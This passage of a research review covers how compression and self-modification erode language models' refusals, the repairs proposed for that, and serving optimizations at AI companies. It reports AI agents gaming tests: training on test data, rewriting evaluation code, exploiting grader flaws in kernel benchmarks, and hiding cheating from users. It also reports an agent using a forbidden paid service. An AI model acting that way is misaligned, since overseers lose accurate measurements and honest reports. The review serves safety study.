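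Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models by strengthening one layer's output along the original refusal direction. The repair reduced most attack success rates by 10 to 41 percent in relative terms and changed scores on general tests by no more than 2 points. In the worst pruned version of Llama 2, the success rate for plain requests fell by a fifth, from 60 to about 48 percent, which is still three times the unpruned model's rate. The researchers tested the repair only on AdvBench, which also supplied some of the prompts they used to find the direction.

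### Loss of coherence in a vision-language model

Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by having an AI judge identify incoherent answers. They gave 420 harmful inputs to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. The last column below is calculated from their results:

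| Version | Genuine refusals | Incoherent answers | Harmful compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

Genuine refusals dropped sharply between 30 and 50 percent pruning, mainly because the model lost general ability and wrote much more nonsense. Among coherent answers, the share of refusals declined fairly steadily.

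Elluru and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible for refusal. One component at a time, they copied activations from a run on a harmless input into a run on the matching harmful input. They measured how much each copy changed the probability of words like "Sorry" relative to words like "Sure". The connector between the image and language parts had the largest effect, followed by attention components in the middle layers.

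But when the researchers pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components, the model still genuinely refused 32.5 percent of harmful inputs, almost the same as the 32.6 percent average after pruning 30 random components. Changing a component's activations can therefore influence refusal even if the component is not essential to it. The test was fairly weak, though, because half the weights in each component remained and the original model refused only 39 percent of the inputs.

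### Concentrated and distributed safety

Whether safety is concentrated in a few layers or spread across many seems to depend on the model. Xu and colleagues, who quantized only the cache, also tested one layer at a time at 3 bits. In Qwen2.5 7B, quantizing the first layer's cache alone eliminated 68.8 percent of refusals. In Mistral-7B, quantizing the most sensitive layer eliminated 34.2 percent, and 12 of the 32 layers each eliminated more than 10 percent when quantized alone. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers passed that 10 percent mark.

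Where the refusal signal sits within a layer also matters. If a whole layer shares one scale, its largest values determine the spacing between allowed values. Suppose most activations lie between −3 and 3 but a few reach −100 or 100. With 15 equal steps, the allowed values are about 13 apart, so everything between −3 and 3 rounds to zero. If the refusal signal is in these small activations, it disappears, and giving them a separate scale can restore it. If the signal is in the large activations, separate scales help little, and the layer may have to stay at 16 bits.

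Xu and colleagues compare a shared scale with separate scales on 20 prompts to decide which remedy a model needs. Finding and testing the remedy takes about 35 minutes on one graphics chip. The remedy recovered up to 97 percent of lost refusals, typically with no more than 7 percent extra memory. The procedure recommended the right type of remedy for all nine models in the main study and for one model from a family they had held back. The remedy changes only how the cache is stored, so the refusal behavior it restored had never disappeared from the weights.

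### Recognizing danger at lower precision

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantized models still recognize danger before they start to answer. At the end of each prompt, they estimated which words each layer was making available for the answer and counted those related to risk, illegality or refusal. They compared 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The recognition score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

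At 8 bits, the scores changed by about 0.01 at most. The 4-bit results were less even:

| Model | Recognition, original | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

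Only the smallest model clearly got worse at recognizing danger, but it did not give harmful answers more often. The three ordinary Qwen3 models also produced relatively more words of compliance on harmful prompts at 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their counts of harmful answers do not support that claim.

Recognition improved in the model whose refusal direction had been removed, perhaps because rounding erased part of that edit, as the rounding argument would predict. That model's low original score does not prove it had stopped recognizing danger. The word list includes refusal words, so a model that recognizes harm but no longer prepares to refuse would also score poorly.

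None of these models became much less safe when quantized, so the study cannot show whether recognition survives in a model that has lost most of its refusals. Kadadekar's tests address that case more directly.

### Safety hidden by reasoning training

Training can also suppress refusals without removing the ability to refuse. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied the Llama and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding examples of safe behavior to the prompt lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 29 to 1 percent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 88 to 77 percent.

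Because of this trade-off, the researchers suspected that the reasoning habit was masking the models' original safety training. To test this, they removed weights that ranked high for reasoning but not for refusing harmful requests. The models became clearly safer, while removing a random 20 percent of the weights made no difference.

The two tests are not fully independent of the method, because the researchers used data from one, AdvBench, to decide which weights to protect and results on the other, JailbreakBench, to choose how much to prune. Still, the effect of the examples in the prompt cannot come from new training, because the weights stayed the same.

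The repair method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of additional weights. The training moves the model's activations on harmful prompts toward those of the pruned, safer version, while keeping its activations on reasoning problems close to what they were before. After 300 training steps on one graphics chip, the Llama model's harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 33 percent to zero, and its mathematics score fell by one point. Its harmful answers on XSTest, which was not used in the tuning, fell from 8 to 2 percent. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 2 points in the models tested. In a medical model, harmful answers fell from 66 to 6 percent, and the score on medical exam questions fell from 77 to 74 percent.

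### Quantizing with an added alignment loss

The quantization objective of Wee and colleagues, which penalizes resemblance to the pretrained model, tries to prevent damage in the first place. For the quantized model, it is:

loss = (distance from the chat model) − 0.75 × (distance from the pretrained model)

The first term covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens at each point, and the second covers the 500 tokens for which the chat and pretrained models' predictions differ most. The method freezes the original weights and learns how to rescale and rotate each layer's numbers before rounding them. It needs no safety data, and it took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for the standard method.

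The gain in Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score comes from the second term, but the score reached 60.1 only when the factor was 0.75. Four other values gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0, and the researchers seem to have chosen 0.75 using the same test. Llama 2 7B gained only 0.8 points over the best standard method.

Their 4-bit version of Qwen2-7B scored higher on SafetyBench and had a lower attack success rate on AdvBench than the other 4-bit versions. The researchers have not tried the method on models above 13 billion parameters or with weight-only quantization. The method also requires the pretrained model, which some developers do not release.

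### Patching a quantized model

*Q-resafe* repairs a model after quantization, in three steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and quantized models, and mark the original's answer as the better one.
2. Estimate how much each weight matters for safety, and select the top 60 percent.
3. Use preference optimization to train the selected weights toward the original's answers, rounding the changes to the model's low-precision format.

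The method repeats the selection periodically because the important weights change during training. One test on a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B used ordinary conversations as prompts. The original model's attack success rate was 0.3 percent.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
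| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Updating a fifth of the weights repaired most of the damage, but a full repair required updating more than half. This is consistent with the claim that safety depends on few weights, because removing a small part can break a behavior even if restoring that part alone does not bring it back.

Ordinary preference optimization of the whole model worked about as well as *Q-resafe* but took three to eight times as long. On two other 4-bit versions, attacks succeeded 1.5 and 2.4 percent of the time after ordinary optimization, compared with 1.6 and 2.4 percent after *Q-resafe*. Selecting weights therefore mainly saves time, and most of the repair probably comes from using the original model's answers.

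The starting rate of 42.2 percent is almost the same as the rate the paper reports for QLoRA, a method that both quantizes and fine-tunes a model. Some of the repaired damage may therefore have come from fine-tuning instead of rounding. The choice of training examples matters here, as it does with healing data. When the training data included ten examples designed to make the model obey any instruction, its final attack success rate was about 13 points above the original model's.

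*Q-resafe* measures safety by responses to harmful instructions and usefulness by two chat tests. If the original model refuses harmless requests, the patch would probably copy those refusals too, as would healing on the original's answers.

### Keeping selected weights at high precision

A simpler option is to leave the most important weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest. *Q-resafe* includes a version of this without retraining. Under one sampling setting, quantizing Llama 2 7B to 4 bits with AWQ raised its attack success rate from 25.1 to 42.4 percent. With the most important weights left at 16 bits, the rate was 25.0 percent.

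Keeping some weights at 16 bits takes more memory. With the paper's default share of 60 percent, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. The model shrinks by 30 percent, compared with 75 percent if all the weights were stored at 4 bits, so an 8-bit version would be smaller.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) uses AdvBench, part of the stereotype test StereoSet, and ordinary text to identify weights that matter more for safety and fairness than for general ability. It then tests for bias on several other datasets, and for safety in English, Korean and Arabic. Quantization harmed safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, and the paper reports that protecting the selected weights reduced the losses in both safety and fairness.

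This is a broader check than most repairs have had. But quantization had barely changed most of Llama-3.1-8B's bias scores, so its results are little evidence that the method can restore fairness after serious damage.

### A lost behavior or a disturbed trigger

At 4 bits and above, quantization more often disrupts what triggers refusal than destroys the model's ability to refuse. The strongest evidence comes from the cache experiments, where refusals disappeared and returned while the weights stayed the same. Chhabra and Khalili's quantized models could still refuse when the researchers added the refusal direction. Quick repairs by retraining are weaker evidence, because a short round of training might teach a model to refuse again even if compression had erased the behavior.

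A model compressed so severely that it writes nonsense has lost more than the trigger for refusal, and training it to refuse again would not make it useful. Compressing the original model less is probably a better remedy than a safety patch.

Repairing a disturbed trigger takes few resources, but the repair has to restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Attack success rates alone do not measure that ability. Repairing one kind of refusal also may not repair the others, because the model represents them along partly separate directions. For example, a repair trained on requests for weapons or malware might leave a model just as likely to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know.

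## Agents that train or modify themselves: controlled experiments

AI agents that learn from their own tasks often become more willing to carry out harmful requests, even when all the tasks were harmless. The best evidence comes from agents that only collect notes, and deleting the notes reverses the change. But later training does not always erode safety. In one experiment, 84 percent of the gains from safety training survived further training for helpfulness. Two benchmarks in which agents train or compress other models measure neither refusal nor honesty, so they cannot show whether these behaviors survive.

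### The update loop

In most of the experiments described so far, people decided how to change the model, but a self-modifying agent decides this itself. It attempts a task, receives feedback such as a test result or a user's rating, proposes a change to itself, and keeps the change if it seems to help. The changed agent then attempts the next task.

A change can affect the agent's model, memory, tools or workflow. Suppose a customer-service agent has just resolved a complaint:

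- **Model:** it fine-tunes its weights on the transcript.
- **Memory:** it writes a note that customers who get refunds give high ratings.
- **Tools:** it saves the script it used to look up the order.
- **Workflow:** it starts drafting three replies to every complaint and sending the best one.

An agent usually decides which changes to keep by whether they help it succeed at its tasks. If those tasks never include a harmful request, a change that weakens refusal won't lower its task score. The averaging argument applies here too, with the task score in place of the error that compression methods minimize. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguishes evidence that a change was useful from permission to reuse it elsewhere. For example, the note about refunds may be accurate but still make a bad rule.

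### Self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested changes to all four parts. For the weights, they mainly examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. A Python program checks the solutions, and the model uses no outside data. The safety tests were HarmBench (400 harmful requests), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code):

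| Starting model | HarmBench, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All ten scores fell. The HarmBench losses are about one to two standard errors, but the SALAD-Bench losses are far too large to be chance. The researchers also repeated the training on two of the 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe answers on HarmBench drifted downward over the 200 steps.

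The choice of starting models makes these results harder to interpret. The two Base models had been pretrained but not turned into chatbots, so they had little safety training to lose. A base model's answer can also be scored as safe because it rambles or misses the point, and practice at solving problems may turn some of those failures into usable harmful answers. The Coder results are more convincing because they are based on refusals. The smaller Coder model refused about 50 of 160 requests before self-training and one afterward, although it had already complied with most of the requests before self-training.

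Two other agents started from models that had already been through post-training. One, based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, practiced on planning tasks that a language model had generated, and its safety score fell too. The other, SEAgent, operates a computer and practices on tasks that get harder as it improves. Its rate of unsafe completions on a set of 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. After self-training, it inserted a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, which it had previously refused to do.

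None of these comparisons includes a model trained for just as long on harmless problems written by people, so they can't show that self-training is worse than other fine-tuning. Other fine-tuning also weakened refusals when Budathoki and colleagues trained students on harmless chats. Elasticity would predict losses in both cases. A short round of safety training repaired part of the damage in the smaller Base model, raising its HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, a difference of only 13 answers.

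### Agents that only take notes

The largest loss that Shao and colleagues found in a well-trained model involved no training at all. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies that had helped. They then gave it the RedCode-Gen requests, with and without these notes in its context:

| Version | Requests refused | Attack success rate |
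|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With notes | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With notes and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. Even without the warning, a quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so working malicious code increased by less than refusals fell.

Because the weights never changed, deleting the notes restores the original refusal rate. Undoing self-training requires a saved copy of the old weights. Either way, the agent also loses anything useful it learned. Deleting a note may not be enough if the agent has turned it into a tool or passed it to another agent. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair these tools and shared copies.

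The experiment compared notes with no notes, so it cannot rule out that any long addition to the prompt would have had the same effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this possibility. Their agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored short lessons, and retrieved the most relevant lessons for each new task. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra detail in the standing instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. On BrowserART, a test of harmful web tasks, the attack success rates were:

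| Model | No lessons | Lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase. In a related experiment with a fixed set of lessons, attack success rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all seven models on all three safety tests. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe.

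Zhao and colleagues also read the cases where lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the lessons described how to carry out a task and so encouraged the agent to act. But in 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly fixed formatting errors that had stopped the agent from completing the task. These lessons made the agent more competent, but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

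Storing refusals of harmful tasks alongside the other lessons kept attack success from rising as much, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Experience that made agents safer

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, report the opposite effect. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after as many as 20 ordinary tasks. All seven responded more safely after 20 tasks than at the start. The share of safe responses rose from 6 to 58 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83 to 92 percent for the largest Gemma 4 model tested.

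Zhao's agents retrieved condensed lessons about how to succeed, while the agents in Sun and colleagues' study saw the ordinary conversation so far. Sun and colleagues found that the users' requests accounted for most of the improvement. When they replaced Llama 3.3 70B's actions in the conversation with short agreeable replies, it gave safe responses 86 percent of the time after 20 tasks, compared with 62 percent when it saw its actual actions. That fits Zhao's explanation that a record of successful action encourages more action. But the same replacement made almost no difference in the largest Gemma model, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

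### Misleading memories and best-of-three workflows

Memories can also lead an agent to pursue good ratings in ways that harm someone else. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on 10 requests after every 10 rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when it abruptly got worse, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test was small, but it suggests that a single event can change an agent that learns through memory, whereas the self-trained models declined gradually.

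In a larger test with 40 cases, several leading models given misleading memories acted against the interests of the user or the company more than 60 percent of the time. Without memories, they never did. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test shows that misleading memories can influence agents but does not measure how often agents produce them.

The workflow experiment has a simpler explanation: selecting answers over refusals could explain much of the fall in refusals, even if the model's own tendency to refuse did not change. A program spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems, producing a workflow in which the model writes three responses and then selects one. Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and attack success rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. If each response had an independent 36.3 percent chance of being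 a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 percent of the time (0.363³). Responses to the same request are not really independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The tool experiments show less about change over time because they did not compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves. When agents built tools and reused them in situations that called for caution, an average of 65.5 percent of cases were unsafe across eight models. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software. The best of six models refused to turn such code into a tool 7 percent of the time, and 69 percent of the time after the researchers told it to check for danger. These are serious weaknesses, but the experiments do not show that self-modification caused them.

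### Failures caused by self-modification and failures due to chance

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with one that could not modify itself, because an agent can behave differently each time it runs, and a failure after a self-made change may have nothing to do with that change. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. During a series of ordinary tasks, the self-modifying agent could rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then prevented further self-modification and gave both agents new tasks in which an earlier shortcut might do harm, for example by revealing private details to the wrong person.

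The self-modifying agents failed 316 of the 720 final safety tests, and their unmodified partners failed none. This difference is mostly due to how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tasks that an unmodified agent had handled safely, then reworded them to look for versions that only the self-modifying agent would fail.

The results for all the candidate tasks, including those the search discarded, give a fairer comparison:

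| Outcome | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-modifying agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unmodified agent failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The self-modifying agents failed 32 percent of the time and the others 24 percent. The difference is 272 failures, about a quarter of all failures by self-modifying agents. Without self-modification, these agents would probably still have failed about three quarters as often. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of self-modification, because the search steered toward tasks that self-modifying agents would fail.

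Self-modification also made the agents more useful. On the final tests, they completed 47 percent of the tasks, compared with 36 percent for their partners. Changes to tools led to the most safety failures. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, instead of by default.

Faulty tools are also hard to detect from an agent's reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning of the model Kimi K2.5 caught 90 percent of the harmful outputs that followed changes to standing instructions, but only 55 percent of those that followed changes to tools. The reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused the harm.

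### Safety training that survived

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that most of the gains from safety training survived subsequent training for helpfulness. Plaut had expected the helpfulness training to undo them. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry some risk. For example, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. A safe agent checks the records or asks the user instead of guessing.

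Plaut used preference optimization to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first for safety and then for helpfulness. AI judges scored the results on tasks that the models had not seen in training. The measure of persistence compares the safety scores of three versions of each model:

persistence = (*safety, then helpfulness* − *helpfulness only*) / (*safety only* − *helpfulness only*)

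In a made-up example where the three versions score 2.4, 1.4 and 2.6, persistence would be (2.4 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4), or 83 percent. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased all the safety gains. Measured persistence averaged 84 percent at each of two training strengths and ranged from 64 to 105 percent across individual models.

When the training order was reversed, on average only 11 and 4 percent of the helpfulness gains survived, so the same training method could clearly overwrite earlier training in some cases. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to have much effect.

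Several differences could explain why safety lasted here but not in the self-training experiments:

- *The behavior.* Safety on ToolEmu mostly means careful use of tools. Checking a patient's records can be both safe and helpful, so helpfulness training does not have to work against it. Refusing a harmful request and completing it are incompatible.
- *The earlier training.* Plaut's models had just learned safety on the same kind of task. The safety training they had received from their developers had done little to make them careful on ToolEmu, and all 19 open models tested there scored poorly before Plaut's training.
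- *The selection of examples.* Plaut chose the training data, and judges had scored every example for helpfulness. Absolute-Zero rewards a model for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. They suggest that the effects of safety training last longer when it covers the tasks an agent later practices, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. Across all of Plaut's trained models, gains in safety usually came with losses in helpfulness, even when the training rewarded both.

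### Agents that train or compress other models

An agent can also train or modify another model, including its own successor. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had 10 hours on one graphics chip to post-train a small base model for one of seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice. None measured refusal or honesty, so an agent had no reason to include safety data.

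In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the official chat versions of the same models. But agents could beat the official versions on a single skill. One agent, which needed to train Gemma 3 4B only for function calling, raised its score on that skill to 89 percent, while Google's own version, trained for many purposes, scored 67 percent. *AutoTrainess* (2026) has since raised agents' scores on this benchmark by giving them prepared procedures for handling data, training and evaluation.

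Some agents also broke the rules. An AI judge flagged 23 cases of agents training on test material, 12 of them in 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent rewrote the evaluation code to inflate its score. Another agent acknowledged that it was not allowed to use a paid service to generate training data, then used it for that purpose after hours of failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. An instruction to preserve refusals could be lost in the same way.

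In *CompressionBench*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight hours to compress models with 27 to 122 billion parameters. Of 36 compressed models, 29 passed the final checks. On average, the best version for each task had 3.4 percent higher perplexity than the original and scored 77.3 percent on three ability tests, compared with 79.6 percent for the originals.

To pass, a model had to fit the storage limit, run correctly and keep at least 80 percent of the original's average score in school mathematics, coding and trivia. None of these requirements covered refusals, so a model that had lost all of them could pass. During the work, agents received feedback on perplexity but not on the final ability tests. Zhong and colleagues saw individual answers change from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, while perplexity stayed nearly the same, so refusals might also change without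 being noticed.

An agent can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit the weights of a small mathematics model to make its answers match reference solutions more closely. By changing less than 0.01 percent of the weights, the agent raised the matching score by 24 to 32 percent on one type of equation. The edited model wrote formulas in the same notation as the reference solutions, but it did not solve more equations correctly. The healing planner that left out safety data was also maximizing the score it had been given.

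Agents can work toward safety when the task calls for it. *RSI Control* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent trains a successor to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites a model's standing instructions and tests each new version before it can replace the current one. Five versions failed the tests and two passed. Together, the two accepted changes cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3 to 26.7 percent and unsafe behavior from 1.1 percent to zero.

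That fall in unsafe behavior was a single case out of 90, too small a difference to show that the new instructions were safer. The gate had also rejected an earlier proposal for one of the accepted changes because a test result was missing, and one failure in 89 cases counted as worse than one in 90.

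## Optimization of deployed models by people and by AI

Companies keep changing how they run their models after release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol now does part of this work on itself. In the best-documented failures, these changes made answers worse, and the companies did not report any loss of refusals. This is weak evidence that safety survived, because their accounts include no comparison of refusals or honesty before and after the changes.

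### GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own serving code

In July 2026, OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, had helped make the GPT-5.6 models cheaper to run. Sol rewrote the production kernels on its own and found calculations that the servers could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. These changes and Sol's broader improvements to the kernels cut serving costs by 20 percent.

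Sol also worked on the small draft model that proposes tokens for it in speculative decoding. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then launched and monitored training, intervening when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. Engineers also used Sol to analyze real traffic, test ways of distributing requests among servers, and tune settings such as batch size for each kind of workload.

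Google DeepMind had reported similar work in May 2025. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose programs, then selects the best ones with automatic tests. It achieved a 23 percent speedup in a kernel used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1 percent.

Some of the efficiency work could change Sol's answers even if the code has no bugs. For example, Sol helped tune how the cache of intermediate results is managed. Storing such a cache at lower precision eliminated many refusals in some of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, and OpenAI doesn't mention whether the new settings do this. The software that assembles the model's context can also change answers, because it cuts off tool results at 10,000 tokens by default.

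### Exact verification and FpSan

Under the strict acceptance rule for speculative decoding, a better draft model changes only the speed. Decoding is faster because the full model accepts more of the draft model's proposed tokens. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, and the full model accepts each with probability *a* until the first rejection. Each pass of the full model then produces (1 − *a*⁵)/(1 − *a*) tokens on average. Raising *a* from 0.70 to 0.775 increases this average from 2.77 to 3.20 tokens, or about 15 percent.

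OpenAI writes that the full model verifies the proposals, but not whether it uses the strict rule or a looser one.

Rewritten kernels have no guarantee like the strict rule's, and rounding makes them hard to check. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1. Faster kernels often add numbers in a different order, so engineers have to tolerate small differences from the old results, and they can mistake the effects of a bug for rounding.

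OpenAI checks Sol's kernels with tools such as FpSan, which replaces this arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, and both sums above equal 1. An engineer runs the old and new kernels on the same input under FpSan and compares the results. If the kernels do the same algebra, the results match exactly. A wrong number or a missing step will usually make the results differ.

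*Schanuel's conjecture and the semantics of FPSan* (2026), by one of the tool's developers, proves this guarantee for addition, subtraction, multiplication and the exponential function, which are enough for matrix multiplication and most of the attention calculation in a language model. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory that mathematicians generally believe. Although equivalent kernels always agree, two kernels that agree on a test input might not be equivalent.

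By design, FpSan does not model rounding, infinities or the real values of 4-bit numbers, according to its manual, Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*. For rounding, Triton recommends ordinary numerical tests. FpSan is also no substitute for a check on timing errors, where the result depends on which of several parallel steps finishes first. It can therefore help show that a new kernel does the intended calculation, but it can't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests at lower precision.

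### GPU code that exploited its tests

Weak checks are risky because AI agents sometimes write code that passes a test without doing the work. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced an agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, that seemed to write much faster kernels. Outside users found faults in the results, and Sakana acknowledged that the agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels skip the correctness check.

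METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported a more elaborate case in June 2025. It had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel. The model's code instead searched the running test program for the answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. The code also disabled a step the grader needed to time it correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a record of similar behavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating when it tested Sol on software tasks, so it did not consider its measurement of Sol's abilities robust. The UK's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12 percent of samples in its cybersecurity tests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. When the institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, Sol often left its cheating out of its reports to the user or played it down, while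 calling it cheating in its private reasoning.

None of this shows that Sol cheated on the production kernels. OpenAI measured the savings across its whole serving system, and those are harder to fake than a result on a small benchmark. But a kernel can run faster by skipping work that no test checks. If the omission affected only a few unusual requests, the savings would still be real, and engineers would need a separate test to find the damage. An agent's own report that its code works is poor evidence, so engineers need tests that the agent can't alter.

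### Safety comparisons in system cards

OpenAI reports no safety tests comparing Sol before and after the efficiency work. The GPT-5.6 system card, which the company published 20 days earlier, compares the new models with older ones but includes no test of whether Sol behaves the same on the new serving code.

System cards may contain indirect evidence of such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those tested at launch, so its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may describe an updated Sol. But OpenAI also changes its policies, test sets and graders over time, and advises against comparing scores between cards. A difference between Sol's old and new scores would therefore not show whether a serving change caused it.

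The GPT-5.6 card describes a method that could test whether safety behaviors survive optimization. Before release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and labeled the new answers automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI reports using the method to compare Sol with GPT-5.5. The same method could detect changes in rare behaviors if it were applied to one model running on old and new serving code.

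Changing how a model is served might also affect the safeguards around it. Sol runs with classifiers that monitor its activations and pause an answer if it may be about to become harmful. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Tiny rounding differences probably don't affect the classifiers, but a change in numerical precision might, even if the model's own refusals stayed the same.

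### The dropped tokens in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the clearest account of a serving optimization that went wrong, and the changes it describes were made by people. It explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes the problem entirely to bugs and says it never reduces quality because of demand.

One bug was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server then excludes the least likely ones. Each model runs on many chips, so sorting all the probabilities took time. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a faster approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and settings, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

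An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 because the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models.

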